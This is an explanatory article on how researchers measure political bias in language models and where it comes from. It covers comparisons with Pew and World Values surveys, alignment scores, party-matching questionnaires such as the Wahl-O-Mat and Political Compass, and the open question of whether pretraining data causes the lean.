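# Political bias in chatbot answers: comparisons with human opinion and the search for causes in training data

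## What does it mean to say that a chatbot is politically biased?

A chatbot is politically biased, in the ordinary sense, if its answers consistently favour one side of political disputes. Since about 2022, researchers have tested for such bias by giving survey questions and election questionnaires to language models, the programs that chatbots run on, and comparing their answers with people's. Most reported a tilt to the left, or at least a poor match with public opinion. But they did not all mean the same thing by bias. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a post about its own chatbot, Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

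In January 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 8,512 US adults whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most, or illegal in all (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026, *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*). Sixty percent chose one of the two "legal" options and 38% chose one of the two "illegal" ones. The "legal" share was 84% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and 36% among Republicans and people who lean Republican.

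When asked about abortion, a language model might pick "legal in most cases" every time. That answer is on the majority's side, but neither party's supporters are nearly so unanimous. The model might instead vary its answers, picking a "legal" option 60 times in 100. Or it might decline to choose and set out the arguments on each side, as Anthropic trains Claude to do. Whether any of these replies is biased depends on the standard of comparison. The way developers make a model explains why it gives one reply rather than another.

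### How a chatbot is made

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The model reads a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model has learned grammar, facts and the patterns of opinion in the text.

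Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built a dataset of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Of these, 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic documents, 7% from computer code, and only 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks.

A small team decided which of those pages, written by millions of people, to keep. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English cut these to under 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Software then sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics, and scored their quality, using examples of good text that included explanations from a Reddit forum and chatbot conversations. To set the share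 of each topic, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would do best on test tasks. The chosen mixture had a far larger share of science and software than the web does. No step sorted text by political leaning, but any of them could have changed how much political text was included and who had written it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which simply continues the text it is given. Given the abortion question, it may pick an answer or write another survey question, since both are plausible continuations. Researchers therefore often measure the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter instead of reading its reply. Base models are still hard to survey. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, got weaker and less consistent answers from them than from finished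 assistants, because base models follow instructions badly.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which chatbots run on. Developers first train it on example dialogues, each with a request and a suitable reply. They then train it on pairs of replies, making the reply judged better more probable. Often they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

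Those examples and judgments can come from a small group of people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes whose preferences the model learned. About 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the examples and judgments. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled the doubtful cases. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

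Developers have since begun to write down the character they want a model to have and to let software do much of the judging. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its models for replies that better match a list of traits. Under one of these, which covers abortion, gun control and immigration, the model should discuss different perspectives "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". The company makes this political choice, but it is at least written down where others can read it.

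Developers can also influence a chatbot's political answers without any training, through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. Anthropic found that these instructions can change political answers substantially. In research summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt moved many models to a more neutral stance. A researcher who tests a chat model without its system prompt may therefore be testing something that the public never uses.

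### Four yardsticks

Researchers have compared chatbots with the average citizen, with the supporters of each party, with a midpoint between parties, and with a rule of equal treatment. An invented example shows how these four standards differ. A country has two parties, L on the left and R on the right, and a survey asks what share of the cost of school meals the state should pay. The average answer is 70%. L's supporters, who make up two thirds of voters, average 80%, and R's supporters average 50%. The parties are further apart than their voters, with L promising 100% in its manifesto and R promising 0%.

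| Yardstick | A chatbot that answers 70% | A chatbot that answers 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizen (70%) | Exact match | 20 points to the right |
| Party supporters (80% and 50%) | Closer to L's supporters | Identical to R's supporters |
| Midpoint of the two manifestos (50%) | 20 points to the left | Exact match |
| Equal treatment | The figure does not settle it | The figure does not settle it |

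A newspaper could truthfully describe the first chatbot as representative of the nation or as leaning toward L, and the second as perfectly centrist or as answering like a typical R voter. Real figures can hide the difference between national opinion and the midpoint between the parties. In the Pew survey, the national share for legal abortion is 60%, which is also exactly halfway between the shares for the two parties' supporters, but that is a coincidence of that question and that month.

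In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared language models with the general public, using a set of Pew survey questions they named OpinionQA. They compared the share of answers that fell on each option, because averages can match even when the spread of opinion differs. One OpenAI model of the time gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, unlike any poll of Americans. The researchers warned that matching the public exactly might be undesirable, and they offered their measure as a way to examine models, not as a target for developers. Public opinion also changes. Support for legal abortion fell from 63% in 2024 to 60% in 2026, so a chatbot whose answers stayed the same would have moved three points to the left relative to the public.

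Comparing a model's answers with those of party supporters shows which party's supporters the model most resembles. A model that always answers "legal" to the abortion question is 16 points from the Democrats and 64 from the Republicans. The comparison does not show what position the model should take, and a model can be closer to one party than the other while being far from both.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the midpoint between left and right is not neutral, because moderate views are also a political position. They argue that taking no position isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever side is already stronger. Measuring bias from the midpoint also creates a practical problem, because the midpoint moves when one party does, and a chatbot can then gain or lose a bias without any change in its answers.

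Under the equal-treatment definition, a chatbot is biased if it serves people on one political side better than people on the other, regardless of where the model itself stands. Anthropic's test gives a model two requests on the same topic, one from each side, and compares the replies. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. By that list, even a centrist opinion counts as bias if the chatbot presents it as its own.

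One objection to equal treatment, raised by Fisher and colleagues, is that giving opposing views equal space may mislead readers about how credible each one is. It is also unclear who should judge whether treatment was equal. Anthropic and OpenAI both used language models as graders. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people instead. Their study covered 20 issues, including legal abortion. They sorted 7,434 Americans by their position on each issue and had them rate chatbot replies. They first set aside every reply for which another reply got more approval from one side and no less from the other. Among the rest, they counted the reply with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides as the most neutral. A refusal that annoys both sides equally has no gap, but it is set aside if some other reply pleases both sides more.

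This test and Anthropic's can give different impressions of the same families of models. In November 2025 Anthropic scored its own Claude models at 94% and 95% for even-handedness and Google's Gemini at 97%. In 2026 Stray and colleagues found that the default replies of newer Claude and Gemini models, and of GPT and Llama, got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, while those of xAI's Grok did not. The tests used different model versions and requests, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that answering each side with similar depth and effort may not satisfy both.

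### Left, right and a second axis

A stance is support for or opposition to one policy or decision, and a lean is a consistent tilt of many stances toward the left or the right. In most of these studies, "left" means more generous welfare, stronger environmental protection, easier immigration, and permissive laws on matters such as abortion and same-sex marriage, while "right" means lower taxes, lighter regulation, stricter immigration rules, tougher policing, and more traditional social norms. Ceron and colleagues, for instance, took 239 statements from voting advice applications (public questionnaires that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. Agreeing that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week counts as support for an expanded welfare state, which is a left-leaning stance.

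Ceron and colleagues call the left-right line a simplification. A lean is an average, and answers on individual issues can differ from it. Stray and colleagues found that on a few of the 20 issues they studied, most of the default replies fell on the conservative side. They avoided using a single line by dividing people into "for" and "against" on each issue.

Some tests add a second line, from libertarian to authoritarian, which measures how much control over personal conduct a person would allow the state. The best known is the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that uses left and right only for economic issues and scores social issues separately. Someone who wants high taxes and strict drug laws scores as left and authoritarian, while someone who wants low taxes and legal drugs scores as right and libertarian. On a single line both might land in the middle, although they disagree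 on both issues. "Libertarian" in such a test refers only to personal freedom, whereas in American politics the word usually implies free markets too.

The labels also vary between countries, because each country's parties combine issues differently. "Liberal" means left of centre in the United States, while in much of Europe liberal parties often favour free markets. Denmark's Social Democrats support both a large welfare state and strict immigration policy. Tax-funded health care for everyone divides the American parties, but Britain's Conservatives have long accepted it. A chatbot that endorses it might therefore look left-wing compared with American voters but unremarkable compared with British ones.

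### Describing a lean and explaining it

A researcher can describe a model's political lean using only its answers and a standard to compare them with. Explaining the lean requires finding out which part of the model's development produced it, and that can't be determined from the answers alone. A lean toward supporting legal abortion, for example, could come from the web pages in the corpus, the filters, the contractors who judged the replies, or a company's written policy.

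Measuring the corpus helps, but a match between corpus and model is only a correlation. Suppose the text in a corpus mostly favours welfare spending, and so does the model. The text may have caused the model's answers. But the lean could instead have come from post-training and still match the corpus, because the people who write example dialogues for post-training belong to the same society as the people who write web pages, and the two groups may hold similar views.

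To test directly whether the training data causes a political lean, researchers would change the political mix of the corpus, pretrain a second model with everything else the same, and compare the two. This is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took 47 of those days. Researchers have mostly used a cheaper experiment, continued pretraining, in which they give a finished model further next-word training on a chosen set of texts. This can show that partisan text can shift a model's political lean, but not that the original corpus gave the model the lean it already had.

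The early studies, in 2022 and 2023, mostly described political bias without tracing its causes. Santurkar and colleagues named internet writers, crowd workers and the designers themselves as people whose views might shape a model, but their survey method could not separate one influence from another. Outsiders could not inspect the corpora used to train the leading commercial models. Then several organisations released corpora that anyone could search, such as the Allen Institute's Dolma. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used five open corpora to compare models' answers on US Supreme Court cases with both public opinion and training text. Ceron and colleagues extended the search to post-training data. Both studies found that models and their training text lean the same way, and Ceron and colleagues describe the link as "associative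 rather than causal".

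## How closely do language models' answers match public opinion surveys?

OpinionQA, a question set that Santurkar and colleagues built, became the usual template for comparing a language model's answers with the public's. It holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. About 2,500 to 10,000 Americans answered each poll, and Pew recorded their age, income, religion, party and other traits. From these data, the researchers could work out how the public as a whole answered each question and how groups such as Democrats, Mormons or people aged 65 and over answered it, for 60 groups in all.

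Only some of OpinionQA's questions are about political issues such as immigration, guns or economic inequality. Others ask how often people worry about their debts, or whether organic vegetables are healthier than ordinary ones. All of these questions count equally toward a model's overall score, so a poor match with the public on OpinionQA is not, by itself, evidence of political bias.

### Reading an opinion from a model

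The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. Four were base models, and the other five had undergone post-training. The smallest, OpenAI's ada, had 350 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the largest had 178 billion.

The researchers gave each model a question, a list of lettered options and a cue for the answer, then recorded the probability of each letter. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to A, 0.15 to B, 0.10 to C, 0.05 to D and 0.15 to E, which stands for refusing to answer, and spreads the remaining 0.25 over other words. The researchers would ignore the other words, set E aside and divide the four remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.60, to get 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. They compared this result, the model's opinion distribution, with the shares of people who had chosen each option, in effect treating one model as a whole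 population.

Refusals needed a separate comparison because they don't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". Pew's respondents refused about 1.5% of the time. The rate was 13% to 21% for the four base models, but only 2% for text-davinci-003, the most recent of OpenAI's post-trained models in the test. Developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious issues, but text-davinci-003 almost always chose an answer when given a list of options.

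### The alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues compared opinion distributions using the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of responses moved times the number of steps they move along the answer scale. Moving every response by one option gives a distance of 1. This suits survey questions because their options usually run in order, so a move from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as a smaller change than a move to "not at all". Many other measures treat all options as equally different.

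The alignment score turns this distance into a number between 0 and 1:

**alignment score = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]**

W is the Wasserstein distance on one question, and N is the number of options, excluding refusal. The distance reaches its maximum, N − 1, when one distribution is entirely on the first option and the other is entirely on the last. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

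An invented question with four ordered options shows what the score can and cannot detect.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance from people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.667 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.667 |
| Model C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.833 |

Model A reverses the public's distribution of answers. To match the public, 30% of its answers must move three steps, from option 4 to option 1, and 10% must move one step, from option 3 to option 2. The work is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0, and the score is 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.667. Model B always gives the public's most popular answer. To match the public, 30% of its answers must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, so the work is also 1.0.

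A model that contradicts the public gets the same score as a model that always gives the most common opinion. Model C, whose answers are effectively random, scores higher than both. A single score doesn't show the direction or kind of mismatch, so researchers have to compare a model's scores for different groups to find a political lean.

### Scores for base and post-trained models

None of the nine models matched the American public closely. Most differed from it about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

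Post-training did not bring OpenAI's models closer to public opinion. When the researchers repeated the test with the answer options in random order, the base model davinci scored 0.804 against the whole public, and the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.682. The main test's scores by political ideology show where the two models differed most.

| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Difference |
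|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model, davinci, came closest to moderates and was about equally far from liberals and conservatives. The post-trained model came closest to liberals, but it was further than davinci from every group, including liberals. The extra distance was about twice as large for the very conservative as for liberals. The post-trained model's scores for those two groups differed by a modest 0.060, which on a four-option question equals the effect of moving 18% of respondents by one step.

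Income and education show the same reversal. Davinci scored 0.801 for people with family incomes below $30,000 and 0.777 for those with $100,000 or more, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708 for the same groups. Davinci was closer to people who had not finished high school than to postgraduates, while text-davinci-003 was closer to postgraduates. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models, so post-training did not automatically move models toward liberal, educated and wealthy respondents.

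The table is not a clean before-and-after comparison either, because text-davinci-003 descends from a later base model than davinci. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups text-davinci-003 matched most closely were similar to the contractors who had rated replies for OpenAI. They did not conclude that the contractors had caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who worked on its commercial models.

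Much of text-davinci-003's low score came from a lack of variety in its answers, as with model B in the invented example. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option. To see whose opinions these were, the researchers replaced each group's answers with the group's most common answer and compared again. In this comparison, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates well on contentious topics. A test that looked only at the most common answers would have rated it highly representative of Democrats, even though Democrats' answers vary far more than the model's.

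All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, the widowed, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. The researchers tried to close such gaps by asking the models to answer as a member of a group. They tested 22 groups on 500 questions that groups often disagree on. They supplied the identity as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend, and kept whichever worked best for each question. Most models improved, but by similar amounts for all groups, so the gaps between groups remained. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 when it answered as a Democrat and 0.748 when it answered as a Republican.

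The group whose opinions a model matched most closely also changed with the topic. The researchers compared each model's closest group on each of 23 topics with its closest group overall. The two were the same on 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model, when averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion. On questions about religion, even text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives.

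### When evenly spread answers look like agreement

Ada, the smallest model, had the highest score for every ideological group, although davinci was 500 times larger. This is odd if a high score reflects a good grasp of public opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offered an explanation that has little to do with opinions.

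Researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large yearly US Census Bureau survey on topics such as work, income and health insurance. All the models favoured the option labelled "A", regardless of its content. To cancel such effects, the researchers put the options in many orders and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options. Most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, but the base models' answers were split about evenly, much as they were on a question about a person's sex. The post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but most were no nearer to the census figures. GPT-4 came closest, and even its answers were nearer to those figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

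Model C has an alignment score of 0.833 with a group that answers 40/30/20/10, but only 0.633 with a group that answers 70/20/10/0. It seems to represent the first group better because that group is more divided, even though the model contains no information about either group.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The base models had seemed closest to people who were poor, moderate, Protestant or Catholic, the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. Every model had poorly matched people aged 65 and over and widowed people, whose answers are the least evenly spread of any age group and marital group, respectively. The apparent neglect of older people may therefore be due more to how much they agree with one another than to the training data.

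The critique is weaker against the liberal shift in text-davinci-003 than against the results for age or income in the base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the order and labels of the options could also explain this shift. But Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their test with shuffled options, and text-davinci-003 still scored 0.708 for liberals and 0.639 for the very conservative, a slightly larger gap than before. They used only one random order per question, which removes less of the bias than averaging over many orders. Still, a preference for "A" should not consistently favour liberals over more than a thousand shuffled questions.

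### Surveys outside the United States

A model whose answers match American opinion may be far from opinion in other countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to those countries. Its question set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which has tracked beliefs in many countries since 1981. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's own post-trained models.

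They also read the answers from the probabilities of the options, but they measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is based on how far each of the two distributions lies from their average. This distance ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "strongly disagree" count as equally far from "strongly agree". It also ranks models differently. On the invented question above, using base-2 logarithms, model A would score 0.61 and model B 0.37, although the Wasserstein distance puts them level. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

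The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were unlike those of people in any country. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of people in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose the economy. The researchers thought the Western tilt probably came from training text that was mostly English and raters who were mostly American. But they were surprised to find that varying the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on which countries the model resembled.

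They then asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. Its answers moved toward that country's, but sometimes went too far and became stereotypes. About 31% of both Americans and Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, while 42% of Russians say it is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked to answer as a Russian, it gave that answer 73.9% and "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, and its written explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity.

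Changing the language had less effect. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. The model's answers in each language were still not closest to the opinions of the people who speak it. For example, when asked in Russian, the model gave answers closer to American opinion than to Russian.

A later study got a different result on the effect of prompt language. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions from 66 countries, using the alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues. In more than 82% of 240 comparisons, prompting in a country's own language instead of English brought the answers closer to that country's opinions. Averaged over the eight models, the score for China rose from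 0.81 to 0.84 with questions in Chinese, and the score for Germany rose from 0.84 to 0.86 with questions in German. The different result may be due to the newer models or to the use of the survey's own translations instead of machine translations, but the study did not separate the two effects.

The Western tilt persisted in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. It did not match China especially well either. For most countries, the average of human answers across the whole survey matched the country's answers better than DeepSeek-R1's did.

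GPT-5 had the highest average score in the study, 0.862. The surveys and the way of asking differed from those used with text-davinci-003, so the much higher score may not mean a large advance. Instead of reading the probabilities of the answer letters, Liu and colleagues had each model write a percentage for every option. Such a list seems more like an estimate of how a population divides than one speaker's opinion.

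### Predicting opinions and expressing them

A model can estimate what people think without answering as they do, just as a pollster who votes Green may know how many voters support the Conservatives. For language models, the difference between these two tasks is large, even for the same question and group.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, measured how closely OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini matched people's answers to 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a member of the group and counted the answers. They also asked it directly what percentage of the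 group would choose each option.

The direct prediction was closer than role-play to the real answers in 77% of the pairs. On a version of the Wasserstein distance that runs from 0 to 1, its average error was about 0.09, while the error of the role-played answers was about 0.11 higher. The role-played answers were less accurate mainly because they varied too little. For many pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the same option all 20 times, which implied that everyone in a group, such as conservative white women in America, held the same view. When the researchers asked for percentages, the same model predicted about as much disagreement as the survey had found, or slightly more.

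The earlier results therefore show how models answered, not how well they could have predicted the public's answers. Text-davinci-003, for example, might have predicted a range of opinion even on questions where it put 99% on a single option. A model with a low alignment score may still contain information about what people think, but predicting their views well doesn't guarantee that it will answer neutrally when a user asks for its own view.

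Gong and colleagues tested only one model, a small one by current standards, and its training data may have included summaries of the survey. But newer models also predict fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on recent European opinion surveys. It examined 382 cases in which a group differed from its country's average by more than chance would explain. The Claude models got the direction of the difference right in 79% to 83% of cases, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A purely statistical model based on demographic data was right in 77%.

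Models' estimates of public opinion can also be politically skewed. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates of the candidates' popularity in the 2024 US presidential election with polls from the time. The polls showed opinion of Kamala Harris almost evenly split, but many models estimated that 60% to 80% or more of Americans viewed her favourably. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, between 5% and 10%, and their direction depended on the poll. Because the models were asked about the public's views, overestimating Harris's popularity is a factual error, not a preference for her. It could arise if the training text was more favourable to Harris than voters were.

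When models answer as members of a group, they often make the groups more distinct and more uniform than they are. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) used data from the 2020 American National Election Studies and found that models consistently overestimated the share of a group that held its main opinion, often to an extreme degree. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured how much of the variation in answers is explained by political views. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in a model.

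*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that answers changed too little with the identity given in the prompt, whereas another study found that they changed too much. On Pew data, replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt may explain the difference between the studies. Either way, the answers a model gives when told to respond as a Republican are poor evidence of what Republicans think.

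### Whether a model should match the public

All these comparisons are based on the view that a gap between model and public is worth knowing about. Whether developers should close it is a separate question. One reason to want a closer match, according to Durmus and colleagues, is that a model that favours certain opinions may spread one worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. OpinionQA's first author, Shibani Santurkar, said that models "should be more closely aligned" with opinion in *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), a news article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute.

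That wish is compatible with the study's warning against using OpinionQA as a target, if the survey is used only to find problems. As Santurkar and colleagues point out, a model that copied human opinion perfectly would copy human prejudice too. GlobalOpinionQA, for example, includes a question on whether men make better business executives than women. If most people in a country said they do, a model that matched that country perfectly would usually say so too. A model also can't match every group at once, because Democrats and Republicans give incompatible answers on guns and abortion. Matching each user's own group instead could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers.

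The score is a poor target because a developer could raise it on some questions by making a model's answers random, as Model C's results showed. Even a perfect match would be of little use in conversation, because each user sees one answer and not the distribution. If a chatbot supported legal abortion 60 times in 100 to match the American public, each user would get a randomly chosen opinion and none would learn how the public is divided. A chatbot that reported the 60% figure would give every user that information without taking a side.

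Some later researchers have nevertheless aimed to match public opinion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the average human opinion distribution may be the ideal for a model that serves many countries. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a population's opinion distribution as often the more useful target, and uses GlobalOpinionQA to test a method that builds a country's likely answers from those of its demographic groups. Matching public opinion is clearly the right aim for a system that forecasts surveys, but Durmus and colleagues declined to name an ideal for a chatbot asked for its own view. They set out to measure which perspectives a model over- or under-represents, not to prescribe how it should reflect human values.

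## Which parties and political positions do chatbots come closest to?

Researchers have used two kinds of questionnaire designed for voters to find out which parties a chatbot resembles. Voting advice applications compare a user's answers with the parties' own, and political orientation tests place the user on a political chart. In most studies, chatbots came closest to green, social democratic and socialist parties in Europe and to the Democrats in the United States, and were furthest from the nationalist right. The studies agree less on how strong this lean is and which issues it covers.

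### From answers to a party match

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which a federal agency for civic education publishes before major elections, has 38 policy statements. The parties submit their official answers, and a voter then answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" to the same statements. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, worked out the scoring rule from the website's code:

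**match = average over all statements of [1 − |party's answer − user's answer| / 2]**

"Agree" counts as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "disagree" as 2. Identical answers earn one point, "neutral" paired with either of the other answers earns half a point, and opposite answers earn nothing. Someone who answered "neutral" to all 38 statements would match every party at 50% or more, so a 50% match does not indicate much agreement.

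A political orientation test scores answers by what its designers count as left or right, rather than by comparing them with parties' positions. The Political Compass has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Its economic and social scales both run from −10 to 10, with negative scores meaning left on the economic scale and libertarian on the social one. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) point out in *The Hidden Bias* that the test's makers do not publish how much each answer counts.

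A result near the centre of such a chart can come from either mild views on everything or strong views on both sides that cancel out.

### ChatGPT's first election questionnaires

In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) tested ChatGPT a few weeks after its release on the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2021 election, the similar Dutch questionnaire StemWijzer, and the Political Compass. They told it to reply only with one of the permitted answers. It agreed with 20 of the Wahl-O-Mat statements, disagreed with 5 and was neutral on 13.

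ChatGPT's best match was the Greens, at 72.4%. It gave the same answer as the party on 21 statements, was half a point away on 13 and took the opposite side on 4. Unlike the Greens, it opposed a general speed limit on motorways and supported abolishing an extra income tax, limiting asylum to victims of political persecution, and letting companies decide whether staff may work from home.

The researchers then ran the German questionnaire five more times: unchanged, in reverse order, with polite phrases added, with every statement negated, and in Spanish. The last column of the table shows the match for a respondent who agrees with every statement, calculated from the parties' answers.

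| Party | ChatGPT, first run | ChatGPT, range over six runs | Someone who always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (socialist) | 67% | 63–75% | 53% |
| SPD (social democratic) | 65% | 58–66% | 66% |
| Greens | 72% | 66–79% | 63% |
| FDP (free-market liberal) | 55% | 47–55% | 57% |
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 55% | 47–57% | 49% |
| AfD (nationalist) | 38% | 32–45% | 50% |

The scores changed by chance alone. When the researchers repeated the same questions, the match with the Greens fell by almost 7 points, and the SPD's lead over the CDU/CSU shrank from 9 points to about 1. One run is therefore not enough to rank parties with similar scores. The Greens' lead over the AfD was more stable, at 21 points or more in all six runs.

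A tendency to agree with statements does not explain ChatGPT's closeness to the Greens, even though the Greens agreed with most of the statements. When the statements were negated, ChatGPT matched the Greens at 75%. A respondent who always agreed would have matched them at only 37%, because agreeing with a negated statement means rejecting the original.

The Dutch questionnaire gave a similar ranking, with the green party GroenLinks at 47% and the Socialists and social democrats at 40% each. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT scored about −7 on the economic scale and −5 on the social scale of the Political Compass, but questions whether such forced answers reveal stable views.

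Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with German voters. They scaled its match scores for six parties to add up to 100%, then subtracted the parties' election results. By this measure, ChatGPT favoured The Left by 13.7 points more than voters did, but most of that gap comes from the method. The Left won only about 5% of the votes cast for these parties, so a respondent who matched all six equally, and so scored 16.7% for each, would have exceeded its result by more than 11 points.

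### Comparing ChatGPT with its own idea of a partisan

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, used the compass questions but did not rely on the test's scoring. They asked the model for its own answers, then for the answers an average Democrat and an average Republican would give, and measured how closely the sets of answers correlated. Because answers vary by chance, they repeated the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the questions each time, and averaged the results.

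The model's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its "Democrat" answers, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The correlation with its "Republican" answers was −0.12, too small to distinguish from no relationship. With its "radical Republican" answers it was −0.86, close to a complete reversal. The correlation was 0.97 with a supporter of Lula, the left-wing president, in the Brazilian version and 0.98 with a Labour supporter in the British one. As a check, the researchers also used 62 questions with no political content, and on these the model's own answers closely matched both its "Democrat" and its "Republican" answers.

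These Democrats and Republicans existed only inside the model. Models often exaggerate the views of the groups they play, so a correlation of 0.96 does not show that ChatGPT answered like real Democrats. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raised this objection and several others in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*

One objection was that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, said the research used "version 3.5". That does not show which model the study tested, because researchers have used the name GPT-3.5 for both text-davinci-003 and the model in ChatGPT.

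Narayanan and Kapoor then put the 62 statements to ChatGPT. When they asked directly for an opinion, GPT-4 declined 52 times and GPT-3.5 declined 33 times. When they made the models choose from a list, both gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. The model had never refused in the original study, and Narayanan and Kapoor attributed this to an even more restrictive prompt.

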